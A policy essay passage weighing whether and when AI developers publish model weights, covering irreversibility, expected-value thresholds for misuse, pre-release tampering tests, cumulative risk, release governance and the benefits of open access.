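Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. If a published model later proves unacceptably dangerous, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) offers only measures outside the model, such as fixing software that attackers might target. It therefore recommends full release only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and any modified versions others may create, including versions without safeguards.

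The decider must also be surer that severe misuse is unlikely before publishing a model's weights than before hosting it. Suppose a release would bring $100 million in benefits and severe misuse would cause $20 billion in harm. If the developer can switch off a hosted model in time to prevent 90% of that harm, release is worthwhile on average when the chance of severe misuse is below 5%. If the weights are published and the developer can't switch the model off, the chance must be below 0.5%. Publishing weights may bring larger benefits, but they would have to be ten times larger to raise that limit back to 5%.

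Waiting also has value, because a developer that holds back the weights can still publish them later. Offering the model on the developer's own servers first would reveal many of its faults. It wouldn't show what people could do after removing the safeguards, so testers would have to try to remove them before the weights are published.

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it studied how well they resisted such tampering. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. But other companies' open models did about as well, which suggests publishing OpenAI's added little danger.

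This kind of argument can fail when developers use it repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can build up over successive releases. If ten releases each raised the risk by 5%, together they would raise it by 63%. Whoever decides on deployment should therefore compare each model with those available several years ago as well as with rival models released last month.

Publishing a model's weights should need its own decision, even if the model has been on sale for a year, and the weights should stay unpublished unless that decision is an explicit yes. When a model is well ahead of anything people can already download, the chief executive shouldn't decide alone, because a mistake could hurt people anywhere and no later chief executive could correct it. The case for outside approval is stronger here than for any other kind of release. A lighter check is enough for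 a model that adds little to what is already public.

There are good reasons to publish weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that published weights let other people reuse, modify and adapt a model. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to a developer, and independent researchers can study the model directly. Customers also keep their access if the developer or a government changes its mind. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, but nobody could have switched off a copy on their own machines. Publishing weights can also reduce the concentration of power that worries Stix and colleagues.

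Refusing to publish may also achieve little. *Beyond the Binary* notes that open-weight models often catch up with closed ones within a few months. But as with foreign models, even a short delay matters when an ability is new.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* summarises work by Seger and colleagues, who recommend staged or restricted access for the most capable models. They think this would preserve many of the aims of openness. For example, researchers could examine a model on the developer's servers. But the hospital would still depend on the developer, and sending the weights to selected users would create copies that could leak. A decider who withholds the weights gives up real benefits, and should reconsider when comparable models become public.
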